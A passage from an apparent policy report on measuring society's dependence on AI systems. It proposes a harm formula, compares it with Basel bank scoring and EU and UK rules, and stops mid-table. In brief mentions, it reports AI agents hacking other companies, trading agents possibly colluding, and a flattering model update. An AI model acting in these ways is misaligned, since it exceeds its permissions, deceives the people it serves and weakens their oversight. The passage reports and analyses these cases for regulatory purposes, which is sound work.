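| Base models | One at 60%, four at 10% | 4,000 | 2.5 |
| Cloud companies | 80% and 20% | 6,800 | 1.5 |

The number of clouds matters for outages, while the number of base models matters for subtle faults. Real markets also seem more concentrated further down the supply chain. According to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning*, the top three cloud providers account for 73% of AI infrastructure across financial firms, compared with 44% for the top three model providers.

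Shared training data is harder to count, because developers rarely disclose exactly what they used and their data may overlap only in part. Testing the products for shared errors avoids this problem. If the ten products had different base models but their errors had a correlation of 0.39, they would be equivalent to only about 2.2 independent products under the formula for panels of models. That is a better estimate of protection against a subtle fault than any count of companies, if the test resembles the work people use the products for.

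A regulator should also calculate the index for critical services alone, because a provider with 5% of the market could supply the fraud checks for every large bank.

### AI agents that react alike

Organisations can also do harm together even when none of their AI systems has made a mistake. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that AI agents acting as intended could react in the same way to the same information or incentives. This could speed up movements of deposits and investments, make markets more volatile, and leave firms and authorities less time to respond.

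A hypothetical bank has £100 billion in deposits and £15 billion in cash or assets that it can sell at once. A rival offers a better interest rate, and customers with a fifth of the deposits would gain by moving. If they notice gradually over ten weeks, £2 billion leaves each week and the bank has time to raise its own rate or find other funding. If their AI agents all move the money in one afternoon, each doing what its owner wants, the bank has to find £20 billion and can't.

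Using different models wouldn't prevent this, because any competent agent would find the better rate. The harm calculation would also omit it, because no individual output is wrong, so the share of uncaught errors is zero. An overseer would have to simulate the agents together. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England is trying this with the Bank for International Settlements in Project Logos, which studies AI agents as portfolio managers in simulated markets.

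Two of the Bank's policymakers had already raised related concerns. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, warned about agents that could amplify a crisis, although The Next Web (2026) noted that firms adopt the same agents because they trade faster and more cheaply than people. Earlier in November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, said that trading agents might also collude and threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. (Liquidity here means the readiness of traders to buy and sell.)

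The warnings are about the future. The committee judged that the use of AI agents in systemically important functions still appears limited, and it cited no case in which agents had destabilised a market. It noted that some banks have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts, which would slow a rush of withdrawals.

### The case for a shared model

One advantage of a shared model is that it costs less to inspect. If 1,000 firms each spend $50,000 inspecting their own models, they spend $50 million on 1,000 fairly shallow inspections. For a tenth of that, they could pay for one $5 million inspection of a shared model. Repairs also reach everyone who uses the model. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, its users didn't have to do anything.

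Sharing a model can also make rare faults easier to find. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same model and each gets 1,000 answers a week. A fault makes one answer in 10,000 wrong, and staff notice a fifth of the errors. A single firm would notice about one error a year and probably dismiss it as bad luck. A developer that collected reports from all the firms would receive about 20 a week. This works only if firms report the errors they find and somebody looks for patterns.

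Using different models often means using a worse one. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but barely changed how often both accepted the same false claim. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. A small drop in one model's accuracy can cancel the benefit of lower correlation. By their formula, two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, with a correlation of 0.36, are both wrong 4.2% of the time. If one is replaced with a model that is wrong 15% of the time, and the correlation falls to 0.26, both are wrong 4.3% of the time. The organisation would also have a worse fallback. A weaker system is worth having as a check only if its errors are very different from the main model's, as a rules engine's might be.

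Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question the moral case against monoculture. Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper that helped start the debate. The two argue that a quick analogy with agriculture isn't enough to show that monoculture is bad, and they doubt that it makes people more likely to be rejected everywhere. They also point out that algorithms can reduce bias and decide more consistently than people do.

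A simulation by Kim and colleagues shows why it is hard to interpret the share of applicants rejected by every firm. Twenty firms hired for the same kind of job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, almost every applicant would have got an interview somewhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. But twenty perfect recruiters would all interview the same best quarter and reject the other 75%. Rejection by every firm is therefore evidence of a shared error only if the rejected applicants were good enough to interview.

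Sharing a model helps most with faults that somebody eventually notices. With a subtle fault, an organisation's best clue may be that its results differ from everyone else's. For example, a bank might find that it is suddenly rejecting twice as many self-employed applicants as its competitors. If every bank uses the same model, they all start rejecting more of those applicants in the same week, and the change looks like a change in the economy. A few banks using other systems would provide a comparison, even if those systems were somewhat less accurate.

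## How can the measurements be combined into one indicator?

Multiplying the measurements together gives an estimate of the harm a subtle fault would do before somebody replaced the system:

H = N × p × (1 − c) × h × (D + R)

| Term | Meaning | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| N | Outputs that people act on each day | AI companies' usage data, corrected for answers that people ignore |
| p | Share of outputs that are wrong while the model misbehaves | Developers' tests, or an assumed fault |
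| c | Share of those errors that users catch | Errors planted among an organisation's own staff |
| h | Average damage per uncaught error | Registers of critical services, plus judgement |
| D | Days until somebody detects the fault | Past incidents, and how often anyone tests the output |
| R | Days until a replacement is running | Fallback drills and estimates of switching time |

This is the earlier four-part calculation with two parts split. The share of outputs that are wrong and uncaught becomes p × (1 − c), and the time becomes D + R.

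Nobody can know p, since it describes a fault that hasn't happened yet. An overseer can compare systems by assuming the same fault in all of them, such as one that makes 1% of outputs wrong. H is then an estimate of how much damage that fault would do if it occurred, regardless of how likely it is.

### Two worked examples

All the numbers here are invented:

| | Hospital tool | Hospital tool with a tested fallback | Recipe assistant |
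|---|---|---|---|
| N | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| p | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| c | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| h | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0.10 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| R | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| H | $900,000 | $610,000 | $15,500 |

The hospital tool produces 20 wrong outputs a day. Staff catch ten, and the other ten together cause $10,000 of damage a day for 90 days. The fallback removes 29 of those days but prevents less than a third of the harm, because the hospital still takes 60 days to notice the fault. Halving the detection time would prevent slightly more harm than the fallback does, and doing both would cut the harm to $310,000.

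The recipe assistant produces 500 times as many outputs as the hospital tool but does less than 2% as much harm. It would need about 58 million outputs a day to do as much harm as the hospital tool. If people use the two systems equally often, the recipe assistant also has 500 times as many users, so an overseer who ranked systems by number of users would inspect it first.

The formula assumes that the hospital keeps using the faulty tool until the replacement is ready, and that staff check no more carefully after a warning. If the warning led them to catch 80% of errors, the total would fall from $900,000 to $720,000. The hospital could also switch the tool off as soon as it found the fault, which would stop the errors but lose the tool's benefits for 30 days. Switching off is worthwhile only if a day without the tool costs less than a day of its errors, so a sufficiently dependent hospital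 might reasonably keep using a tool it knew to be faulty.

Using averages can also give the wrong total. Suppose that half of the hospital tool's errors are in routine cases, where staff catch 90% of them and each uncaught one does $100 of damage. The other half are in complicated cases, where staff catch 10% and each uncaught one does $1,900. The averages are still 50% and $1,000, which give $10,000 of damage a day, but the true figure is $17,200 because the errors that people miss are mostly the more damaging ones. An analyst should therefore either calculate H separately for each kind of case or average h over only the errors that people miss.

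If many organisations share a model, an overseer would add up H across all of them. Sharing can also change the inputs. R may rise if every hospital needs a replacement in the same week, and D may fall if somebody pools the hospitals' error reports.

### How supervisors score banks

Bank supervisors have combined measurements into one score since the early 2010s. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, scores large banks on how much their failure would damage the world economy. High-scoring banks must hold extra capital, which is shareholder funding that can absorb losses. The committee's *Global systemically important banks* specifies that the score measures the impact of a failure, not its likelihood, much as H does when every system is assumed to have the same fault.

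The score has five categories, each worth 20%:

| Category | What supervisors measure |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims and liabilities in other countries |
| Interconnectedness | Assets and liabilities with other financial firms, and securities issued |
| Substitutability | Clients' assets in custody, payments, underwriting and trading volume |
| Complexity | Derivatives traded off exchanges, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale |

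The calculation goes as follows:

1. For each indicator, divide the bank's amount by the total for all banks in the sample and multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the total scores 300.
2. Average the indicators within each category. In substitutability, underwriting and trading volume count half as much as the other two.
3. If the substitutability score is above 500, reduce it to 500.
4. Average the five category scores. The cutoff for a systemically important bank is 130, and each further 100 points moves it up a bucket.

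The extra capital is 1% of the bank's risk-weighted assets in the lowest bucket and 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3.5% in the next four. The 2026 list contains 29 banks, according to the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). JPMorgan Chase is the only bank in the fourth bucket, and the fifth is empty.

The cap in the third step can substantially lower a bank's score. An imaginary bank that scores 300 for size, 200 for cross-jurisdictional activity, 200 for interconnectedness, 300 for complexity and 800 for substitutability would average 360 without the cap, which would put it in the third bucket. The cap reduces the average to 300, which moves the bank to the second bucket and lowers its capital requirement by half a percentage point. JPMorgan and Citi have avoided higher requirements this way, according to *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges*.

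The Committee introduced the cap because substitutability was affecting the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody more than it had intended. But customers of those banks would have the most trouble finding another provider. A similar cap in an AI score would hide the worst cases of dependence, since the lack of a fallback is a large part of dependence. The Committee has said it wants to find a method that would let it remove the cap.

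Two other features of the Basel score would cause trouble if regulators copied them for AI. First, scores are relative, so if every bank doubled in size, no score would change. An AI score built this way could stay flat while a whole country's dependence doubled. Second, an item's actual share of the score can differ from its official weight. American regulators use a second score, which replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term funding from financial markets. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) explains that this item was supposed to make up 20% of the score but has made up about 30%, partly because there was little data when the regulators set its weight. Regulators setting weights for an AI score would have far less data.

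American banks have to use whichever of the two scores requires more capital. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, December 2026) reported that six of them faced higher requirements under the US rules than under the Basel rules. The two methods score the same banks differently even though they share most of their indicators, so a regulator shouldn't expect any formula for AI to produce a ranking that no one disputes.

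The Federal Reserve also found a problem with ratios. The American score divides a bank's short-term funding by its risk-weighted assets, so a bank can lower its score by adding assets without reducing that funding. The Federal Reserve now proposes to use the absolute amount of short-term funding. The same problem affects the British survey of financial firms, where the share of AI systems with high materiality fell while the number of such systems rose. A firm could lower its share by adding trivial tools, but that would not lower H.

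### Adding and multiplying

The Basel score adds its items together, which lets a high score on one item make up for a low score on another. Suppose an overseer scored the hospital tool and the recipe assistant in the Basel way, giving each system its share of the total for the four inputs on which they differ:

| | Hospital tool | Recipe assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs per day | 0.2% | 99.8% |
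| Damage per uncaught error | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Days to detect | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Days to replace | 96.8% | 3.2% |
| Average | 65.9% | 34.1% |

The hospital tool scores about twice as high as the recipe assistant, although its H is 58 times as large. The recipe assistant's errors do almost no damage, but its huge number of outputs largely makes up for that in the score. If the hospital added its tested fallback, the scores would be nearly tied at 54.2% and 45.8%, but the hospital tool's H would still be 39 times as large.

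Adding is more reasonable for banks. A bank's failure can do great damage because the bank is huge, even if its business is simple, so the categories are partly separate ways for a failure to become a disaster. The terms of H are steps in a single process, so if one is missing, the rest don't matter.

When the measurements are multiplied, one bad estimate can decide the result. If h is ten times too high, so is H, even if the analyst measured everything else carefully. In the additive score, no single item can move the average by more than 25 points. The worst case is a hospital that reports c as 100% because a doctor reviews every output. H is then zero, and the tool drops to the bottom of the list because of a claim the hospital may never have tested. Given how many errors people missed in experiments, an overseer should not accept a very high c without a test using planted errors.

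An overseer can still use a simple scorecard, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. On a scale where each extra point means a tenfold increase, the hospital tool scores 3.3 for outputs, −2.3 for the share that is wrong and uncaught, 3 for damage and just under 2 for days. These add up to about 6, or roughly $1 million. Officials could round to the nearest point, since most of the estimates are only about that precise.

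### How the ranking changes with the inputs

Add a third invented system, a bank's tool for screening loan applications. People act on 10,000 of its outputs a day, and a fault makes 1% of them wrong. Staff catch 80% of the errors, each uncaught error does $300 of damage, and it takes 45 days to detect the fault and another 45 to replace the tool. The first row of the table uses these original estimates, and each later row changes just one of the inputs:

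| Change | Hospital tool | Loan tool | Recipe assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **$900,000** | $540,000 | $15,500 |
| Hospital staff catch 80% of errors, not 50% | $360,000 | **$540,000** | $15,500 |
| Bank staff catch 50%, not 80% | $900,000 | **$1,350,000** | $15,500 |
| The hospital has a tested fallback | **$610,000** | $540,000 | $15,500 |
| One uncaught recipe error in 100,000 does $1 million of damage | $900,000 | $540,000 | **$1,565,500** |

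The hospital and loan tools swap ranks when staff catch more or fewer errors than expected, and the changes in the table are well within the range that experiments have found. The recipe assistant stays last under any modest change. It ranks first only in the final row, where a wrong recipe occasionally omits an allergen warning, which raises the average damage per error about a hundredfold.

An analyst can estimate how far off H is likely to be. Suppose that N could be wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction, the share of errors missed by a factor of 2.8, the damage per error by 5, and the number of days by 3. If all four were wrong in the same direction, H would be off by a factor of 84. Independent mistakes partly cancel out, however, and the usual way to combine them is

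ln F = √((ln 2)² + (ln 2.8)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 3)²)

where ln is the natural logarithm and F is the factor by which H could be wrong. This gives an F of about 10.

The same sum shows that damage per error is the measurement that most needs improving. Knowing it exactly would reduce F from 10 to about 5, while knowing N exactly would reduce F only to about 9. AI companies are publishing more and more detail about use, which mainly improves the estimate of N. With these ranges, money would be better spent on measuring the damage that errors cause in critical services.

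If a factor of 10 covers 90% of the possibilities for each system, and the logarithms of the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that a ranking of two systems is correct depends on how far apart the estimates are:

| Larger estimate divided by smaller | Chance that the ranking is correct |
|---|---|
| 2 | 64% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 58 | 98% |

So the formula can separate the hospital tool from the recipe assistant, but not reliably from the loan tool. These chances are somewhat pessimistic, because some mistakes affect every system alike. If people everywhere miss twice as many errors as the experiments suggest, every H doubles and the ranking stays the same. An overseer should sort systems into broad groups, each covering perhaps a tenfold range, without arguing about the order within a group.

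### Gaming the score

Organisations will try to lower a score that costs them money, as banks have done. Most of the Basel indicators measure a bank on a single day, usually 31 December, so a bank can lower its score by shrinking just before that date and growing again in January, a practice called window-dressing.

Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, tested whether the score causes banks' year-end reductions. Using data on 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022, they compared those close to a bucket threshold, which gain most from a small reduction in their score, with the rest. The two groups behaved much alike until the rules took effect in 2016. Afterwards, the banks near a threshold cut their derivatives significantly more at year-end. They attribute about half of the year-end fall in derivatives to the rules, or around €30 trillion in the face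 value of contracts. These derivatives make up only 6.67% of the score. The evidence for a similar effect on short-term secured lending was weaker.

Window-dressing can change which banks count as important. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that it kept three European banks off the list altogether between 2014 and 2020. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues point out in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* that it can also distort the ranking, because some banks find it easier than others to shrink for a day. The Institute of International Finance, which represents banks, argued in its response to the Basel Committee (IIF (2024)) that window-dressing the scores is unlikely, because they are relative and no indicator correlates closely with the total. But a bank just above a threshold needs only a small reduction in its score to drop a bucket.

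Regulators have responded by replacing snapshots with averages. The Federal Reserve proposed in March 2026 that banks average daily figures for assets they can trade quickly and monthly figures for most others. The proposal would also narrow the bands, so that a small change in score no longer causes a large jump in capital. According to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026), the steps would shrink from half a percentage point to a tenth. The Basel Committee (2026) published final rules against window-dressing in October.

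An AI company could game the score by selling one model under five names, each with too few users to attract attention. A hospital could game it by bringing back retired radiologists for the week of a fallback drill. Counting outputs by base model would deal with the first, and unannounced drills would make the second much harder. If oversight jumped at a threshold, companies and hospitals would have more reason to game the score. An overseer could instead increase checks gradually as H rises, even though the estimate of H is too rough to rank similar systems.

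The overseer wants some attempts to lower the score, such as a hospital building a real fallback, which reduces its H and makes its patients safer. But a bank can also lower its score by shrinking for one day in December, which makes nobody safer. Each input should therefore be hard for an organisation to improve without improving the thing it measures. R meets this standard fairly well if somebody rehearses the switch without warning, and c meets it if an outsider plants the errors. N is easier to manipulate, because a company has some freedom in deciding what counts as one output.

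A Basel Committee discussion paper acknowledged that indicators may stop predicting risk once regulation relies on them, according to GlobalCapital's *Basel Committee looks into simplifying regulation*. Regular review helps. The Committee's rules call for a review every three years, but that is much too long for AI, given how fast its use changes.

### Getting the data

Neither AI companies nor the hospitals and banks that use their models can calculate H for a model as a whole. The companies know how many outputs their models produce, but usually not what happens afterwards. Hospitals and banks know what an error would cost them and how long a replacement would take, but not how many others use the same model. Both groups also have commercial reasons to keep their figures private.

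Banks had similar reasons not to report, but supervisors required them to. The Basel sample includes the 75 largest banks, any bank on the previous year's list and others that national supervisors add. All must submit the full data to their supervisors, and those with exposures above €200 billion must also publish their 13 indicators. Reporting is expensive, so there is always pressure to exempt more banks. A proposal to raise the threshold to €350 billion could exempt 24 of them (Walker, 2026, *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*).

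A regulator would need only totals from the AI developer, such as the number of outputs per base model in each sector, so nobody would have to hand over conversations. The organisations that use the model would supply c, h and R. A size threshold would need exceptions, because a company that supplies a tool to fifty grid operators would fall below any sensible threshold. National supervisors' power to add banks to the sample is a useful precedent.

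Where an organisation doesn't supply a figure, the regulator could fill in a cautious one. If a hospital had never tested its staff, the regulator might assume that they catch only 20% of errors, which would raise the hospital tool's H from $900,000 to $1,440,000. The hospital could bring H back down to $900,000 by running a test that showed a catch rate of 50%. This gives organisations a reason to measure, but only if the defaults are worse than most of the true values. Defaults would help less with open-weight models, where the regulator would depend entirely on the organisations that run them.

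The figures would be harder to check than banks' accounts, which have auditors and long-established definitions. One AI company might count an agent's eight-hour job as one output, while another might count it as several thousand. A regulator would have to define "output" before anyone could interpret the figures.

### Harms without a price

Putting a dollar value on h is uncomfortable when the damage is a death, a wrongful conviction or a slanted answer about an election. Many people would reject the calculation, and they would have good reason to if a regulator treated that value as a fact.

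One way around this problem is to leave h out and report the number of uncaught errors, N × p × (1 − c) × (D + R), alongside a description of what a typical error does. The hospital tool would have 900 uncaught errors and the recipe assistant 155,000. Officials would then have to compare 900 wrong medical decisions with 155,000 bad meals, which most people could do without putting a price on either.

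Harder comparisons may need only a break-even value. For the recipe assistant to match the hospital tool, its average error would have to do $5.81 of damage. People can agree that a bad recipe usually does less damage than that without agreeing on the exact amount. If they disagree about whether a harm is above or below the break-even value, the disagreement is about values or missing facts, and a formula shouldn't hide it.

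Regulators can also overrule the formula. The Basel Committee lets supervisors add a bank that scores below the cutoff, but only in exceptional cases and with documented, verifiable evidence. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower its requirement than to raise it, presumably because countries are tempted to favour their own banks. An AI regulator could use the same rule to add a model whose main danger is to elections or courts, and would be wise to be equally suspicious when a government asks for lighter oversight of a developer from its own country.

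### Rare disasters

H is an average, so two systems with the same H can carry very different risks. Suppose a second tool also makes 900 uncaught errors before its hospital replaces it, and each error has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing $100 million of damage but is otherwise harmless. Its H is $900,000, the same as the original hospital tool's. About 99 out of 100 such faults would do no damage, but the other would do $100 million. That loss could bankrupt a hospital that could pay for the original tool's errors out of its budget.

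One option is to report a plausible worst case beside H and give a system extra attention if either figure is high. For the second tool, the entry might read "$900,000 on average, $100 million at worst". Keeping the figures separate also makes clear which one rests on evidence. A hospital can test its staff's catch rate in a month, but no record of past errors would be long enough to show whether the disaster happens once in 100,000 errors or once in a million, and that difference alone changes H tenfold.

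Anyone with some imagination can find a worst case for almost any system, even a recipe assistant that gives wedding guests food poisoning. An overseer would therefore need to ask for a specific chain of events, including the safeguards that would have to fail, and have someone outside the organisation judge whether it was credible. The overseer should also look for cases where errors do more damage together than separately. Wrong drug doses in ten hospitals may be separate accidents, but ten wrong instructions to one electricity grid in the same minute could cause a blackout. Multiplying the average harm per error by ten would miss that extra damage.

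## Which laws and standards already tie oversight to dependence?

From January 2027, ChatGPT will face extra duties in the EU because so many people use it. Financial regulators in Britain and the EU already supervise cloud companies because banks would struggle to replace them. But no law sets how thoroughly a model's answers must be checked based on a measurement of how far people depend on it. The nearest equivalents are safety standards for aircraft and industrial equipment, and the rules for models that banks use.

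| Scheme | What triggers it | Main duties | Does it cover wrong output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Training compute or capability | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Yes, but mainly for a few severe risks |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Use in a listed area, such as credit scoring | Accuracy, risk management, human oversight | Yes |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess and reduce risks, pay for audits, share data | Yes, if it creates a risk to society |
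| EU rules on critical technology providers | Financial firms' reliance and lack of alternatives | Submit to inspections and recommendations | Partly |
| UK critical third parties regime | Danger to the financial system if a service fails | Resilience, testing, incident reporting | Partly |
| Industrial and aviation safety standards | Severity of a failure | More rigorous design and checking | Yes |
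| UK principles for banks' models | Materiality and complexity | Validation and monitoring | Yes |

### Training compute and reach under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the necessary "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*). Engineers commonly estimate this figure by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) and by the number of tokens of training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. Training a specialised tool for grid operators, with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, would take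 about 6 × 10²¹, less than a thousandth of the threshold, even if every power station in Europe relied on the tool.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Most of these describe the model itself, such as its size, training data, the tasks it can do and how autonomously it works. Two others, the number of registered end users and the model's reach among businesses, describe its use. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The annex sets no such number for end users.

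Both criteria count a model's users without considering whether those users have a fallback. Ten thousand firms that write newsletters with a model would count the same as ten thousand hospitals that diagnose patients with it. The count can also miss indirect users, such as hospitals whose appointment software runs on the model.

The Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, so wide reach alone isn't enough. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of "specific" and reluctantly conclude that a risk counts only if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. On this reading, if an old model and a new one both got 1% of drug doses wrong, the errors wouldn't be a systemic risk, however many hospitals used either model. They also warn that a model could lose its classification when better ones appear, even though people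 use it in the same way as before. Yet dependence on a system often grows over time, because organisations take years to build their procedures around it.

Developers of models with systemic risk have four extra duties, which Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, set out. They must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
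- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of open-source models are not exempt, which matters because there is little data on how much those models are used.

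These duties concern what a model does, but a July 2025 code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, concentrates on four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model with an unintended aim could fall under loss of control, and the cybersecurity duty should make tampering harder. Ordinary training flaws are covered least. Hacker and colleagues point out that the four risks include neither discrimination nor large-scale false information, although developers could still identify both through a more general step in the code.

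The classification is also all-or-nothing. Carey argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) that this abandons proportionality, the central principle of regulating by risk. The provider of a model that hardly anyone uses can have the same legal duties as the provider of one that half of Europe's hospitals can't work without.

The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It first used that power to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the first real test of the rules. The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other companies, though Constantin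 (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers this. The investigation concerns the models' conduct and would be much the same if nobody depended on them.

### Uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk

Another part of the AI Act classes systems as high-risk based on their use, either as safety components of certain products or for certain work in listed sectors. The listed uses include credit scoring, hiring, and safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. The grid operators' tool would probably qualify if a failure could endanger people or property, even with only fifty users and a tiny model.

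Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, achieve appropriate accuracy and design the systems so that people can oversee them. They must also help those people stay aware of automation bias. These requirements are the closest EU law comes to basing checks for wrong output on how critical a system is.

The list still doesn't account for the fallback, so the duties are the same for a control room that rehearses without its tool every month and for one where nobody remembers the old procedure. It also leaves out critical uses that nobody planned, such as a doctor consulting a general chatbot between appointments. Carey calls this a blind spot because the Act assesses systemic risk in the model, but the harm arises in the systems built on it, many of which fall outside the high-risk list.

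These duties were mostly due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses, so the rule that best fits the grid tool does not yet apply. The EU made the change in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus (Morrison Foerster, *European Digital Compliance*, 2026).

### The Digital Services Act's 45 million users

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

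*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, about 3.5 times the DSA threshold. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service creates, pay for independent audits, publish reports and give researchers access to data. The risks include effects on elections, public security, fundamental rights, minors, and users' physical and mental well-being.

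Mental well-being is on this list. Hacker and colleagues think the law identifies systemic risk better than the more recent AI Act does. The law doesn't require a risk to be specific to the most advanced services, and a service people have used for years stays covered as long as it has enough users.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, says that it covers the part that retrieves information but not the chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine are less definite, noting that the decision doesn't seem to separate the two functions and that OpenAI must also assess "related systems", which could include the chat. The flattering replies of April 2025 came mainly from ordinary chat, so whether the law would cover a similar fault could depend on how far the designation extends.

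The timing of the checks could be a problem too. Companies must assess their risks at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. OpenAI treated the April 2025 update as routine and launched it after tests that looked good, so it might well have decided that no new assessment was necessary. Outside researchers might find such a fault faster. Any qualifying researcher can use data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but most conversations are private, so vetted researchers' right to request internal data is probably more useful.

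The overlap between the two European laws could also weaken the checks. If a very large search engine contains an AI model and the company manages its risks under the Digital Services Act, the AI Act's introduction suggests presuming that the company has met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless there are significant risks that the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that this presumption works only if the company examines the model and the service together. Otherwise, OpenAI could assess how ChatGPT chooses its sources without testing the model for a subtle slant.

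A threshold of 45 million users is easy to check, and a fault in a service that large can reach a lot of people. But the threshold measures only use, so in the harm formula it helps estimate N, the number of outputs people act on, and not the damage each error does. A medical chatbot with 44 million users who rely on it heavily would fall below the threshold, as would every tool built for specialists.

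### Critical suppliers to banks

Two regimes come much closer to measuring dependence, but only in finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It lets supervisors designate a technology supplier as critical based on its systemic importance, its role in essential financial activities and the available alternatives, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Supervisors judge the alternatives partly by how much time and money a firm would need to move its data and work to another supplier, which is close to R, the number of days until a replacement is running. Financial firms must also keep registers of their technology contracts, which give supervisors data for this test.

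In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable.

The supervisors can demand information from a critical supplier, inspect it and recommend changes. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of the service. That threat is least credible when the firms have no alternative, and a lack of alternatives is one of the reasons for designating a supplier as critical.

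Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The Treasury had found that more than 65% of British organisations relied on the same four cloud providers. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November.

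Neither regime has designated a company for being an AI developer. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models, but they were designated as cloud providers. The British designations cover only specific systemic services, so Google's doesn't automatically extend to its Gemini models. A committee of MPs had recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England replied in April that an AI provider could qualify if the failure or disruption of its services endangered financial stability (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). By early December the Treasury had designated the cloud companies the MPs were worried about, but no specialist AI company.

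Both regimes were designed for outages and cyberattacks, but each has a rule that could apply to some wrong output. DORA's definition of an incident includes damage to the integrity of data, which should cover tampering with a model's files. British rules require critical third parties to manage changes to their services carefully, which could help when an AI company updates a model. A training flaw is harder to cover because the service is running and nobody has altered any data, yet the answers are wrong. A supervisor might be able to call that a "failure", but neither regime requires a supplier to show that its model's answers are right.

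The British regulators may face this question before they designate any AI developer. In its statement on the designation, BlackRock mentioned Aladdin, the investment platform it provides to other financial institutions. If Aladdin underestimated the risk of one kind of bond, many investors could buy too much of it at the same time, even with no outage.

### Levels of rigour in safety engineering

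Engineers have long demanded more checking where a failure would be worse. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a system that has to act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, each level limits how often it may fail when needed:

| Safety integrity level | Permitted chance of failure when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
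| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

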